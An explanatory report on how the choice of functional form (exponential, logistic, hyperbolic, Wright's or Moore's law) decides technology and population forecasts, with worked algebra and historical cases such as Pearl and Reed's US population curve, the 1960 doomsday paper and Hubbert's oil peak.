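# How the Choice of Curve Has Decided Technology Forecasts

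## How can two curves fit the same past and disagree about the future?

Trend extrapolation is a widely used method of forecasting technology. A forecaster fits a curve to past measurements, such as the price of a solar panel or the number of transistors on a chip, and extends it to predict future values. The forecaster first has to choose the type of curve, which statisticians call the functional form. Here, "curve" means this type of equation, before any numbers have been put into it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that had checked such forecasts against data held back from the fit. They counted 16 uses of S-shaped curves, nine of exponentials and three of curves that relate cost to production, and noted that success depends on selecting a suitable curve.

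The data often don't settle which curve to use. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to measurements that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had interpreted as showing exponential growth. On their curve, the slowdown had already begun.

### Six curves and what each assumes

In the formulas below, *y* is the quantity being measured, *t* is time and *e* is about 2.718. *X* is cumulative production, the number of units ever made. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates or assumes.

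| Curve | Formula | Picture | Belief about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | A straight line on ordinary graph paper | Every year adds the same amount |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(kt) | A line that steepens in proportion to its height | Every year adds the same percentage |
| Power law | cost = a·X^(−b) | A steep early fall in cost, then an ever gentler one | People learn by making things |
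| Logistic | y = L / (1 + a·e^(−kt)) | A symmetric S that flattens at the ceiling L | Growth feeds on itself until it runs out of room |
| Gompertz | y = L·e^(−a·e^(−bt)) | A lopsided S with a long upper half | There is a limit, and it slows growth early |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (T − t) | A line that reaches infinity at the date T | Growth raises its own growth rate |

Moore's law, in its general form, is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law is the hypothesis that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

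The curves that run in time are easiest to tell apart by how their percentage growth rate changes as the level rises. On an exponential, the rate stays at *k*. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the rate on a logistic as k(1 − y/L), where y is the level and L is the ceiling, so it is close to *k* at the bottom, half of *k* at half the ceiling, and zero at the top. The halfway mark is also the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. On a Gompertz curve, the rate falls with the logarithm of the distance to the ceiling, and the inflection point comes sooner. Biologists use both curves for body growth, and *Aging, Maturation and Growth of Sauropodomorph Dinosaurs as Deduced from Growth Curves* puts the inflection point at 50% of final mass on the logistic and about 37% on the Gompertz.

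The hyperbolic curve is a form of superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) derived the hyperbolic curve from a population whose growth brings more technology, which raises the number of people the Earth can support and so allows further growth. If the growth rate rises with any positive power of the level, however small, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

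The equation dy/dt = r·y^p, where dy/dt is the speed of growth, covers three rows of the table. It gives a straight line when p = 0, an exponential when p = 1, and a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time when p is above 1. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses exponents between 0 and 1 for the early weeks of epidemics, and *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) covers exponents above 1. A small change in p can be enough to change the type of curve. If y starts at 1 and r is 0.35 a year, raising p from 1 to 1.1 makes y reach infinity within 29 years.

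### Fit is one thing, forecast another

Forecasters usually draw these curves on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line. A logistic starts straight, then flattens towards its ceiling, while superexponential growth bends upwards. A power law becomes straight when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows production instead of time.

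To forecast with a curve, the forecaster must first find its constants, and the standard method is least squares. For each trial set of constants, the forecaster measures the vertical distance from every data point to the curve, squares the distances and adds them up. The best fit is the set with the smallest sum. According to Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecasters using Moore's law usually fit the logarithm of cost. A miss of 10% then counts the same whether the product costs a dollar or a thousand dollars.

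A small sum of squares shows that a curve passes close to the points the forecaster already has, but not that it will pass close to later ones. When Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to sparse and noisy series, among them world population since the year 0, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. On the population data, curves with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration, and a fit that left the date free gave 2078. Yet the growth rate of the world's population had peaked around 1970. In 1998, in work that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated series from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to the right curve.

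The remedy is hindcasting, which means fitting a method to data up to a past date and scoring its forecasts of what came next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They fitted each candidate curve by least squares, forecast later costs, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of forecast and actual cost, so that a forecast of double the actual cost counted as much as a forecast of half. One candidate, the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but produced such large and inconsistent forecast errors that they dropped it from the comparison. They attributed these errors to overfitting, meaning that the formula was flexible enough to fit chance fluctuations in the past data as well as the trend.

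Hindcasting can also miss an upcoming bend. If all the data come from before the bend, an exponential will score well in every round.

### How a logistic passes for an exponential

The logistic and the exponential are the pair that causes the most trouble, and a few lines of algebra show why. Take the logistic

y = L / (1 + a·e^(−kt)).

Far enough back in time the term a·e^(−kt) is enormous, the 1 beside it stops mattering, and the curve is indistinguishable from

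E = (L/a)·e^(kt).

This is the matching exponential, with the same growth rate and the same distant past. Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = a·e^(−kt) / (1 + a·e^(−kt)) = 1 − 1 / (1 + a·e^(−kt)) = 1 − y/L.

The logistic falls below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, for example, the logistic is 5% below the exponential. An exponential is the limit of a logistic as its ceiling goes to infinity, and *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) uses this limit to write both curves as one formula. The gap between the curves is the only evidence in the data of whether the ceiling is finite.

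Ordinary noise is large enough to hide the difference between two curves. Farmer and Lafond estimated, for each technology, the typical size of the yearly shock that moves cost off its trend. It was about 5% for styrene, 8% for black-and-white television sets and 10% for titanium sponge. Laser diodes, whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.36 a year, had yearly shocks of about 29%.

Suppose that a technology improves at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year, which compounds to 42% annually, and stands today at 5% of a ceiling nobody knows about. Ten years ago it stood at 0.16% of that ceiling, and over the decade of data since then, the logistic and its matching exponential have never been more than about 5% apart. Ten years from now, the logistic will have reached 64% of the ceiling and the exponential 174%, a factor of about 2.7. After 15 years the factor is 11, because the logistic has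 almost flattened out while the exponential has reached ten times the ceiling.

The problem is slightly worse in practice, because a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the data. Least squares tilts the line slightly to reduce the gap between it and the data. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of eleven noise-free yearly points from this logistic has a growth rate of 0.346 and comes within 1.4% of every point. Its forecast is still 2.5 times the logistic's after ten years and 10 times after 15.

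Perfect measurements of a logistic's early growth would be enough to work out its ceiling, but this isn't true of some other S-shaped curves. Sandberg and colleagues describe one in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Even infinitely many error-free measurements from the lower half of that curve would not show where the ceiling is. Fitting a logistic to them would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the assumed shape, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

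### When the curve decides the forecast

A forecast was *decided by the curve* if curves that fit the past about equally well differ, at the date in question, by more than each curve's own forecast error. A smaller disagreement doesn't show that the choice of curve mattered. If two curves differ by 30% at a date for which each, judging by its record, would miss by a factor of two, the choice between them hardly matters.

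Applying it takes two measurements, once the fits have turned out to be about equal. One is the spread: fit the rival curves to the same data and divide one forecast by the other. The other is the error within a single curve, meaning how far its forecasts miss when nobody changes the type of equation. Hindcasting supplies that figure directly. For exponentials there is also a formula, which Farmer and Lafond derived by treating a technology's progress as a steady drift plus random yearly shocks that accumulate. If *K* is the estimated size of the yearly shock, *m* the number of yearly changes in the data and *τ* the lead time, meaning how many years ahead the forecast looks, the expected squared error of the logarithm is

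K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks accumulating. The τ²/m comes from estimating the trend on limited data, and it is the larger term once the forecast period is longer than the period the data cover.

The table applies the criterion to the worked example, using data on ten yearly changes. All entries are factors, so 2.0 in an error column means the exponential is typically off by a factor of two.

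| Lead time | Spread: exponential ÷ logistic | Own error, yearly shocks of 10% | Own error, yearly shocks of 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 15 years | 11 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

With shocks of 10%, the spread between the curves overtakes the forecast error at about six years, so the choice of curve decides the ten-year forecast but not the five-year one. With shocks the size of those for laser diodes, the spread does not overtake the error until about year 13. (The error columns are for the exponential. A logistic with a known ceiling should err less at long lead times, so using the exponential's error makes the test stricter.) Because the answer depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and how noisy the technology is, even for the same two curves and the same growth rate, any claim that the curve decided a forecast needs to specify the date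 being forecast.

Climate scientists make a similar division when they run many models side by side. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) splits the total variance of the output into the average variance within each model, the variance between models, and the change over time that the models share. The criterion is roughly whether the variance between models has grown larger than the variance within them. The balance shifts with lead time here too, and *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) notes the same dependence for the several sources of forecast uncertainty.

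The criterion works less well when the ceiling is unknown. A logistic with a free ceiling includes the exponential as its extreme case, so if the data don't determine the ceiling, the logistic's error range includes both futures. By the criterion, the choice of curve then doesn't decide the forecast. That is correct, but the forecast still depends on the ceiling the forecaster assumed. Whether anyone can estimate a ceiling before growth slows is therefore a separate question.

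A single model can fit an epidemic's past well and still allow very different futures. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection under lockdown to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted those counts well, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown then in force would bring about a peak at all. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. Better data would not have made the forecast reliable. When the researchers generated a complete, error-free series from the model itself and fitted the model to the growing phase, the possible paths still diverged.

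## Which well-known forecasts were decided by the curve?

Arguments about extrapolation rely on a few famous forecasts that were wrong. In some cases growth stopped, and in others it continued long after forecasters expected it to stop. The forecaster may have chosen the wrong type of curve, or may have used a wrong input, such as a policy assumption or an estimate of how much oil is in the ground, that would have made the forecast wrong with any curve. To tell which, one has to take the data the forecaster had and see what forecast a different curve would have produced.

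### A ceiling for the United States

Early in 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic to the thirteen US census counts from 1790 to 1910. With population *y* in millions and *x* in years since 1780, their curve was

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313x)),

which levels off a little above 197 million. They had a reason for the shape as well as a good fit. In the passages that Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints, they assumed that a population grows in proportion to its size and to the room still unused. An empty country encourages large families and draws immigrants, and both effects weaken as it fills. They also wrote that fitting a curve to past counts can't by itself reveal the law behind them, and they limited the forecast to a future without any "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances".

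The forecast was very good for thirty years. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, found that it was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and about 4% too high in 1940. They then refitted the logistic to all sixteen counts and got a lower ceiling of 184 million. They wrote that both versions fitted the record very well, and declined to guess which would do better in 1950. The 1950 count was higher than both versions predicted.

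The cubic y = a + bt + ct² + dt³ is a useful comparison with the logistic. It has no ceiling and isn't based on any theory of population. Fitted by least squares to the same thirteen counts, it has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.48 million people, compared with 0.46 million for the logistic, though it uses four constants and the logistic uses three. The table gives all figures in millions, with the later counts from *U.S. Population Data*.

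| Year | Logistic, data to 1910 | Logistic, data to 1940 | Cubic, data to 1910 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 136 | 133 | 154 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 144 | 179 | 151 |
| 1970 | 168 | 160 | 238 | 203 |
| 2000 | 185 | 174 | 348 | 281 |

For 1940, the two curves fitted to the early data gave figures 13% apart. This is less than the cubic's error of 17%, so the choice between them did not yet decide the forecast. For 2000, they differed by a factor of 1.9. Adding thirty years of data changed the logistic's figure for 2000 by only 6%, which is a rough measure of the error within that type of curve. The choice of curve therefore decided the forecast for 2000, and the true figure was about midway between the two. A parabola, whose typical error on the early counts is twice as large, gives 285 million for 2000, which is almost exactly right. That is luck, but nobody in 1920 could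 have ruled out the parabola based on its fit.

The forecast failed because of the curve, not because Pearl and Reed put in a bad ceiling. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the extra growth after 1930 to the United States being an open system, which people can enter from outside. Pearl and Reed had also allowed for such changes, promising a new logistic whenever conditions changed. But they had never measured the country's capacity independently. Their ceiling of 197 million came from the fit, so it was only as good as the assumption that the growth rate would keep falling in a straight line as the population rose. A logistic fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, and even that curve starts at 7.8 million people in 1790, when the census counted 3.9 million.

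### World population and 13 November 2026

Forty years after Pearl and Reed, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois made the opposite assumption about crowding. People can communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment, and its growth rate should rise with its size. They fitted the resulting hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. With *t* as the calendar year, it was

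N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960, fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years. The curve typically deviated from the data by about 7%. Its denominator reaches zero on the date in the title, at which point the predicted population becomes infinite.

That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. For the middle of 2025 the formula gives 131 billion, against a real population of about 8.2 billion. But in 1994 the real population was still higher than the formula predicted, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure from the curve at around 2000, when the formula gives 7.0 billion and the true figure was about 6.2 billion. The growth rate had stopped rising three decades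 earlier, but the slowdown took that long to show in the size of the population.

Other curves would have fitted the same history. *Footprints to singularity* offers one in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so that population rises faster and faster but never becomes infinite at a finite date. It matches all the figures from 1700 to 1987 within 10%. For 2000 it gives 6.7 billion, only 4% below the hyperbolic curve, a gap smaller than the hyperbolic curve's typical deviation from its own data. For 13 November 2026 it gives 13.7 billion, where the hyperbolic curve gives infinity. (Its constants come partly from data after 1958, so this is a comparison of shapes and not a fair hindcast.)

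The 1960 paper gave its date an error of 5.5 years. If the explosion came 5.5 years late and nothing else in the formula changed, the hyperbolic curve would still give 33 billion people on the original date, more than twice the rival's figure. The choice of curve therefore decided the forecast for 2026, though it hardly mattered for 2000. The end date was uncertain, as in Johansen and Sornette's fits. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with an end date around 2100, and *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit to the equation and still finds a curve that fits reasonably well.

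Assuming a ceiling worked no better for world population than for the population of the United States. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how Pearl and others proposed one carrying capacity for humanity after another, and how the world's population passed each one. Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated world population, each time because of an assumption about how crowding affects growth that the existing data could not test.

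### Vehicles of near-infinite speed

In 1953, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine published the curve in an essay, *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*, which Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dates to May 1961. An excerpt survives as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

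Stine's data began with a man walking at 4 mph in 30,000 BC and ran through horses, ships and trains to aircraft, which went from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. The line bent upwards even on logarithmic paper. When extended, it became vertical, and Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", or perhaps sooner. The essay sets no limit at the speed of light. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, suggests that a charitable reader could take "near-infinite" to mean light speed, and points out that even a 100-ton ship travelling close to that speed would carry the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. Stine also forecast enough energy for this, because another of the curves put the sun's energy output at one person's disposal by 1981.

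An exponential fitted to the aircraft alone gives a very different forecast. Aircraft had reached twice the speed of sound, which is about 1,300 mph at high altitude, so their speed had grown by about 8% a year since 1903. An exponential at that rate also passes fairly close to Stine's figures for the years between. It reaches about 13,000 mph in 1982 and the speed of light in the 2120s.

Neither curve matched what happened. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph in 1969, well above the exponential curve, and no crew has gone much faster since. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the plateau for aircraft at about 3,500 km/h (roughly 2,200 mph), where the last generation of engines reached its limits and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. The Technium, a technology blog, reports a talk by George Whitesides, the head of Virgin Galactic. He showed the top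 speed of human vehicles levelling off in recent decades and calculated that they could reach light speed by 2060 if tenfold gains resumed.

The curve decided this forecast more completely than any other here, because an exponential remains far from infinity even when it is wrong by a factor of ten. Stine also weakened the forecast by joining several unrelated technologies in one line, as Broderick objects. Stine had noticed that each vehicle's speed rose sharply and then levelled off, and that only a new kind of vehicle kept the combined line climbing. Extending the line therefore meant assuming that new kinds of vehicle would arrive more and more often. Stine saw support in curves for life expectancy, population and knowledge, which also went vertical before 2000, but they agreed because they all had the same shape.

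### Oil production and the size of the total

In 1956 Shell geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve to forecast the peak of US oil production. The area under the curve is the total amount of oil the country will ever produce. Hubbert took that total from sources other than the production data and tried two values. A total of 150 billion barrels put the peak around 1965, and 200 billion put it around 1970.

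Production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, then fell by almost half, to about 5 million in 2008. Few long-range technology or industry forecasts have a better record over fifty years. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Annual production passed the 1970 level in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

Hubbert's two forecasts used the same type of curve and followed the same history up to 1956. They differed only in the assumed total of recoverable oil, and that alone moved the peak by five years. The total mattered far more over the long run, because a fixed total forces production down once half the oil has been produced. The forecasts later failed because shale oil made the total much larger, and any curve constrained to the old total would have missed the later rise in production.

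Many of Hubbert's successors have estimated the recoverable total from production data instead of supplying it as an input. Steve Sorrell and Jamie Speirs reviewed this practice in 2010 and found that different curves can fit a region's production about equally well but imply different recoverable totals. The total therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, as Pearl and Reed's 197 million did.

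### Slowdowns that came late

Most of the forecasts so far either projected continued growth or set the limit too low. But forecasters have repeatedly expected trends in solar power and birth rates to flatten almost immediately. The blog Astral Codex Ten lists both in what it calls a hall of fame of misidentified S-curves.

The solar figures come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). A chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compares the forecasts in successive editions with the actual record. Edition after edition forecast that the amount of solar capacity added each year would stay nearly flat from the date of publication, while actual additions kept climbing. The world installed roughly 17 gigawatts in 2010 and roughly 600 gigawatts in 2024, about 35 times as much.

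Astral Codex Ten describes the growth as continuing at the same rate every year, but it slowed. Annual additions grew by about 50% a year between 2000 and 2010, then by an average of about 29% a year through 2024. If the earlier rate had continued, additions would have reached nearly 5,000 gigawatts in 2024, eight times the real figure. An exponential drawn in 2010 would therefore have been a poor forecast, though still better than a flat line, which would have been wrong by a factor of 35.

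By the criterion, the curve did not decide the solar scenarios. Additions had been growing at 50% a year, and a flat line never fitted them about as well as a rising one did. The scenarios showed flat additions because of what the agency assumed about policy and cost. The agency replies to its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each works out what would follow from a stated set of policies, so it has not failed on its own terms if governments then adopt stronger ones.

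This describes scenarios fairly and places the error in the inputs, but it does less to explain why the error went the same way for so many years. When an assumption proves too cautious ten times in a row, there is a trend in the errors, and a reader who wants to know how much solar power to expect would do well to correct for it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot seem to have made a similar distinction. Umpleby's website lists a 1962 follow-up by them titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

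The United Nations projections of birth rates are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten shows that in countries where births have been falling steadily, the UN has repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow, and the decline has then continued. It has to slow eventually, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, so the dispute is only about when.

Forecasts of South Korea's birth rate depend heavily on the choice of curve. The number of children a woman would have at current birth rates fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. A straight line through those two points gives 0.07 in 2033 and reaches zero a year later. An exponential decline through them gives 0.37 in 2033, and a rate that levels off at once stays at 0.72. The line and the exponential agree to within a few percent between the two points, but differ by a factor of five ten years later. The Korean rate has seldom changed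 by more than about a tenth in a single year, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to be that large. The straight line had the better record for years, but it must eventually fail because the rate cannot fall below zero. The rate rose slightly in 2024, to 0.75. Astral Codex Ten says the flattening may have begun there, while rates in Chile and Colombia were still falling.

The UN was right about the shape of the curve but wrong about the date, as Pearl and Reed were about the slowing of American growth. A forecast based on an S-shaped curve can fail this way even when a limit exists, because the forecaster has to know where the curve bends. Cesare Marchetti's older energy forecasts, which fitted logistic curves to the market shares of successive fuels, had the same problem.

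### What a collection of failures leaves out

These forecasts are famous because they were wrong, except Hubbert's, which is famous because it was remarkably accurate at first. People who collect such cases usually choose ones that support a point they want to make. Astral Codex Ten argued against those who expect AI progress to level off soon, using three forecasts of slowdowns that did not arrive on time. Sullivan used Stine's forecast to warn about naive extrapolation.

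A collection of past forecasts can be one-sided. *Conservatives* quotes F. H. Clauser, who wrote in 1967 that whenever someone compared old predictions about aircraft, engines and radar with what followed, the engineers and scientists had been too cautious because, faced with difficult immediate problems, they imagined a natural barrier that would flatten the curve. Stine had drawn the same lesson in 1961, writing that scientists' estimates had always been too conservative, and that even science-fiction writers had been too timid in using a straight exponential, which put a Moon landing around the turn of the century. Relying on this history of forecasts that were too low, he chose a steeper curve, which produced one of the most extravagant overestimates on record.

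The same years produced forecasts that came true but that hardly anyone now cites. An editor's introduction to Stine's essay lists several. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and expected the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980 and a trip to the Moon in the last decade of the century. Two years later, it pooled opinion again and expected a person in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Stine also credits the Air Force curve, the same one that went vertical in 1982, with predicting in 1953 that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so then, but Stine told the story only after the event.

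Nobody can estimate a failure rate from a handful of well-known misses. Forecasters have made thousands of trend forecasts, and people remember the strangest, so one would expect to find half a dozen misses whether one forecast in two failed or one in fifty. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to choose technologies without regard to how their forecasts turned out, apply the same methods to all of them, and count the successes along with the failures.

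## Does cost fall with time or with production?

Nagy and colleagues applied the same test to dozens of technologies to examine an old disagreement about why technologies get cheaper. Moore's law ties the fall in cost to time, and Wright's law ties it to cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 for the cost of building a given model of aeroplane, and early studies found that this cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) extends Wright's law to language models, using training data and computing power in place of the number of aircraft built.

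The two laws suggest different causes for falling costs. Under Moore's law, cost falls at the same rate whether factories are busy or idle. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that people learn by making things, so cumulative production measures how much effort they have put in. A forecaster can use Moore's law to calculate the cost in a given year directly, but has to predict production first to use Wright's law.

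### Six formulas for a falling cost

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. In the table, *y* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is time in years, *q* is production during the year and *x* is cumulative production, including that year's. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates by least squares.

| Law | Formula | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = log B − m·t | Whatever happens as time passes |
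| Wright | log y = log B − w·log x | Everything made so far |
| Wright, lagged | log y = log B − w·log(x − q) | Everything made up to last year |
| Goddard | log y = log B − s·log q | The scale of this year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = log B − s·log q − w·log(x − q) | Scale and past production |
| Nordhaus | log y = log B − m·t − w·log x | Time and production |

Goddard's formula does not include learning. Under it, a factory that makes a million units a year has a lower cost per unit than one that makes a thousand, however long either has been running. The last two formulas each combine two explanations and so have an extra constant to estimate.

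### The test on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected every dataset they could find that covered both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years. The 62 they found were 10 to 39 years long and covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products such as beer.

They hindcast each series from successive starting years. After they dropped Nordhaus's formula, this gave 37,745 errors, measured in logarithms. Errors grow with lead time, so they needed a way to compare short forecasts with long ones. They found that the square root of the error's size rises roughly linearly with lead time. For each law, they therefore estimated a starting error and a yearly increase, and also how far each technology departs from the average.

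| Score | Range across the five laws | Range across the technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.10 below average to 0.17 above |
| Yearly increase | 0.024 to 0.028 | 0.018 below average to 0.015 above |

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was significantly worse than the others at short lead times. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula's errors grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, and Nagy and colleagues attributed this to the formula's extra constant. Moore's law's errors also grew faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline significant.

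These gaps between laws are small compared with the differences between technologies, which Nagy and colleagues describe as about ten times larger. The starting errors span 0.03 across laws and 0.27 across technologies, and their yearly increases span 0.004 and 0.033. Knowing the product is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust a cost forecast than knowing which law the forecaster used. Beer and aluminium, for example, are two of the most predictable products.

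Wright's law also had an advantage because Nagy and colleagues scored it using the cumulative production that each technology actually reached, which a real forecaster would not have known. For their own forecast of solar electricity prices, they used Moore's law, which doesn't need a production forecast.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar comparison on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. They fitted both laws to six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, again taking future production as known. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better overall. Its advantage looked larger in the longest-range forecasts, but there were few of those.

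An earlier test, by Alberth in 2008, found Wright's law far better than forecasts based on time, but it measured lead time in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. The larger and later tests both point to a near tie.

### Why the two laws agree

Devendra Sahal explained the tie in 1979, long before anyone had measured it. Suppose that cost falls at a constant rate *m* and cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*:

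y = B·e^(−mt) and x = A·e^(gt).

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level, t = (1/g)·log(x/A). Putting that into the first equation gives

y = B·(x/A)^(−m/g).

If cost falls exponentially with time at rate m (Moore's law) and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law, falling as a power of cumulative production with exponent w = m/g. The converse also holds, so while production grows exponentially, no amount of cost data can distinguish the two laws.

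Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. They estimated *m*, *g* and *w* separately for each technology, and the estimates of *w* clustered tightly around *m*/*g*. The table shows the same check for five of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied. The rates are average yearly changes in the logarithm.

| Technology | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m/g | Wright's exponent, estimated directly |
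|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is poor for laser diodes and wind turbines, the two products whose cumulative production grew most unevenly from year to year.

Such unevenness is rare because one good or bad year makes little difference to a large cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If production grows at 0.30 a year, the yearly swings in the growth of cumulative production should be about 39% as large as the swings in the growth of production. At 0.10 a year, the figure is 22%. The growth of black-and-white television production typically varied by 37 percentage points from year to year, but the growth of the cumulative total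 varied by about nine. On a logarithmic scale, cumulative production therefore rises almost steadily with time.

The same smoothness explains why Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast badly. The formula includes both time and cumulative production. When the logarithm of cumulative production is a straight line in time, the data determine only the combined effect, m + w·g, and any split between the two terms fits equally well. Random noise then determines the split that least squares produces.

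If a technology's cost has been falling at 0.10 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.30, several pairs of the constants m (for time) and w (for production) fit the record equally well. One pair is m = 0.10 and w = 0. Another is m = −0.20 and w = 1, which would mean that time raises the cost and production more than offsets the rise. A third is m = 0.40 and w = −1. If growth in cumulative production then slows to 0.20 a year for the next decade, the first pair gives a final cost of 37% of today's, the second gives 100% and the third gives 14%. Moore's law and Wright's law avoid this problem because each attributes the whole fall to one cause, which may be wrong but keeps the forecast stable.

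### When production stops growing

If annual production of the same technology now stays at its current level, Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs. With *m* at 0.10 and *g* at 0.30, the Wright exponent is one third. After steady growth at 0.30 a year, cumulative production equals annual production divided by 0.30, or about 3.3 years' worth. Ten more years at the current level quadruple that total. Under Wright's law, cost therefore falls to 4^(−1/3), or 63% of its starting value. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so it falls to e^(−1), or 37%.

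During the growth phase, cumulative production doubled every 2.3 years. Once annual production levels off, the next doubling takes 3.3 years, the one after that 6.7 and the third 13.3. Under Wright's law, progress therefore slows when production stops growing, even though the formula contains no ceiling.

The two laws fitted the past equally well, so the case meets the first condition of the report's criterion. The next table compares their spread with the typical error of Moore's law. The error comes from Farmer and Lafond's formula, using 40 yearly changes and yearly shocks of 15%, both close to the figures for solar modules.

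| Years after growth stops | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law | Spread (factor) | Own error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 74% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 37% | 63% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 14% | 52% | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The spread exceeds the error just after year ten, so even if growth ended abruptly, the choice of law would take about a decade to become decisive for a technology like solar power.

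The laws would also give different forecasts if growth in solar production suddenly accelerated, a case Nagy and colleagues consider. Cost would then fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's. They suspect that Moore's law may do significantly worse over long periods, because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over such periods. They couldn't test this because their database contains too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth.

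That gap comes partly from how researchers assembled the data. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database, which consists of learning curves from earlier publications, is not a representative sample of products. They also kept only technologies with growing production and a significant rate of improvement. They left out the electric range, whose production had not grown at all, because their method of estimating earlier production doesn't work at zero growth. Products with flat production could have helped distinguish between the two laws.

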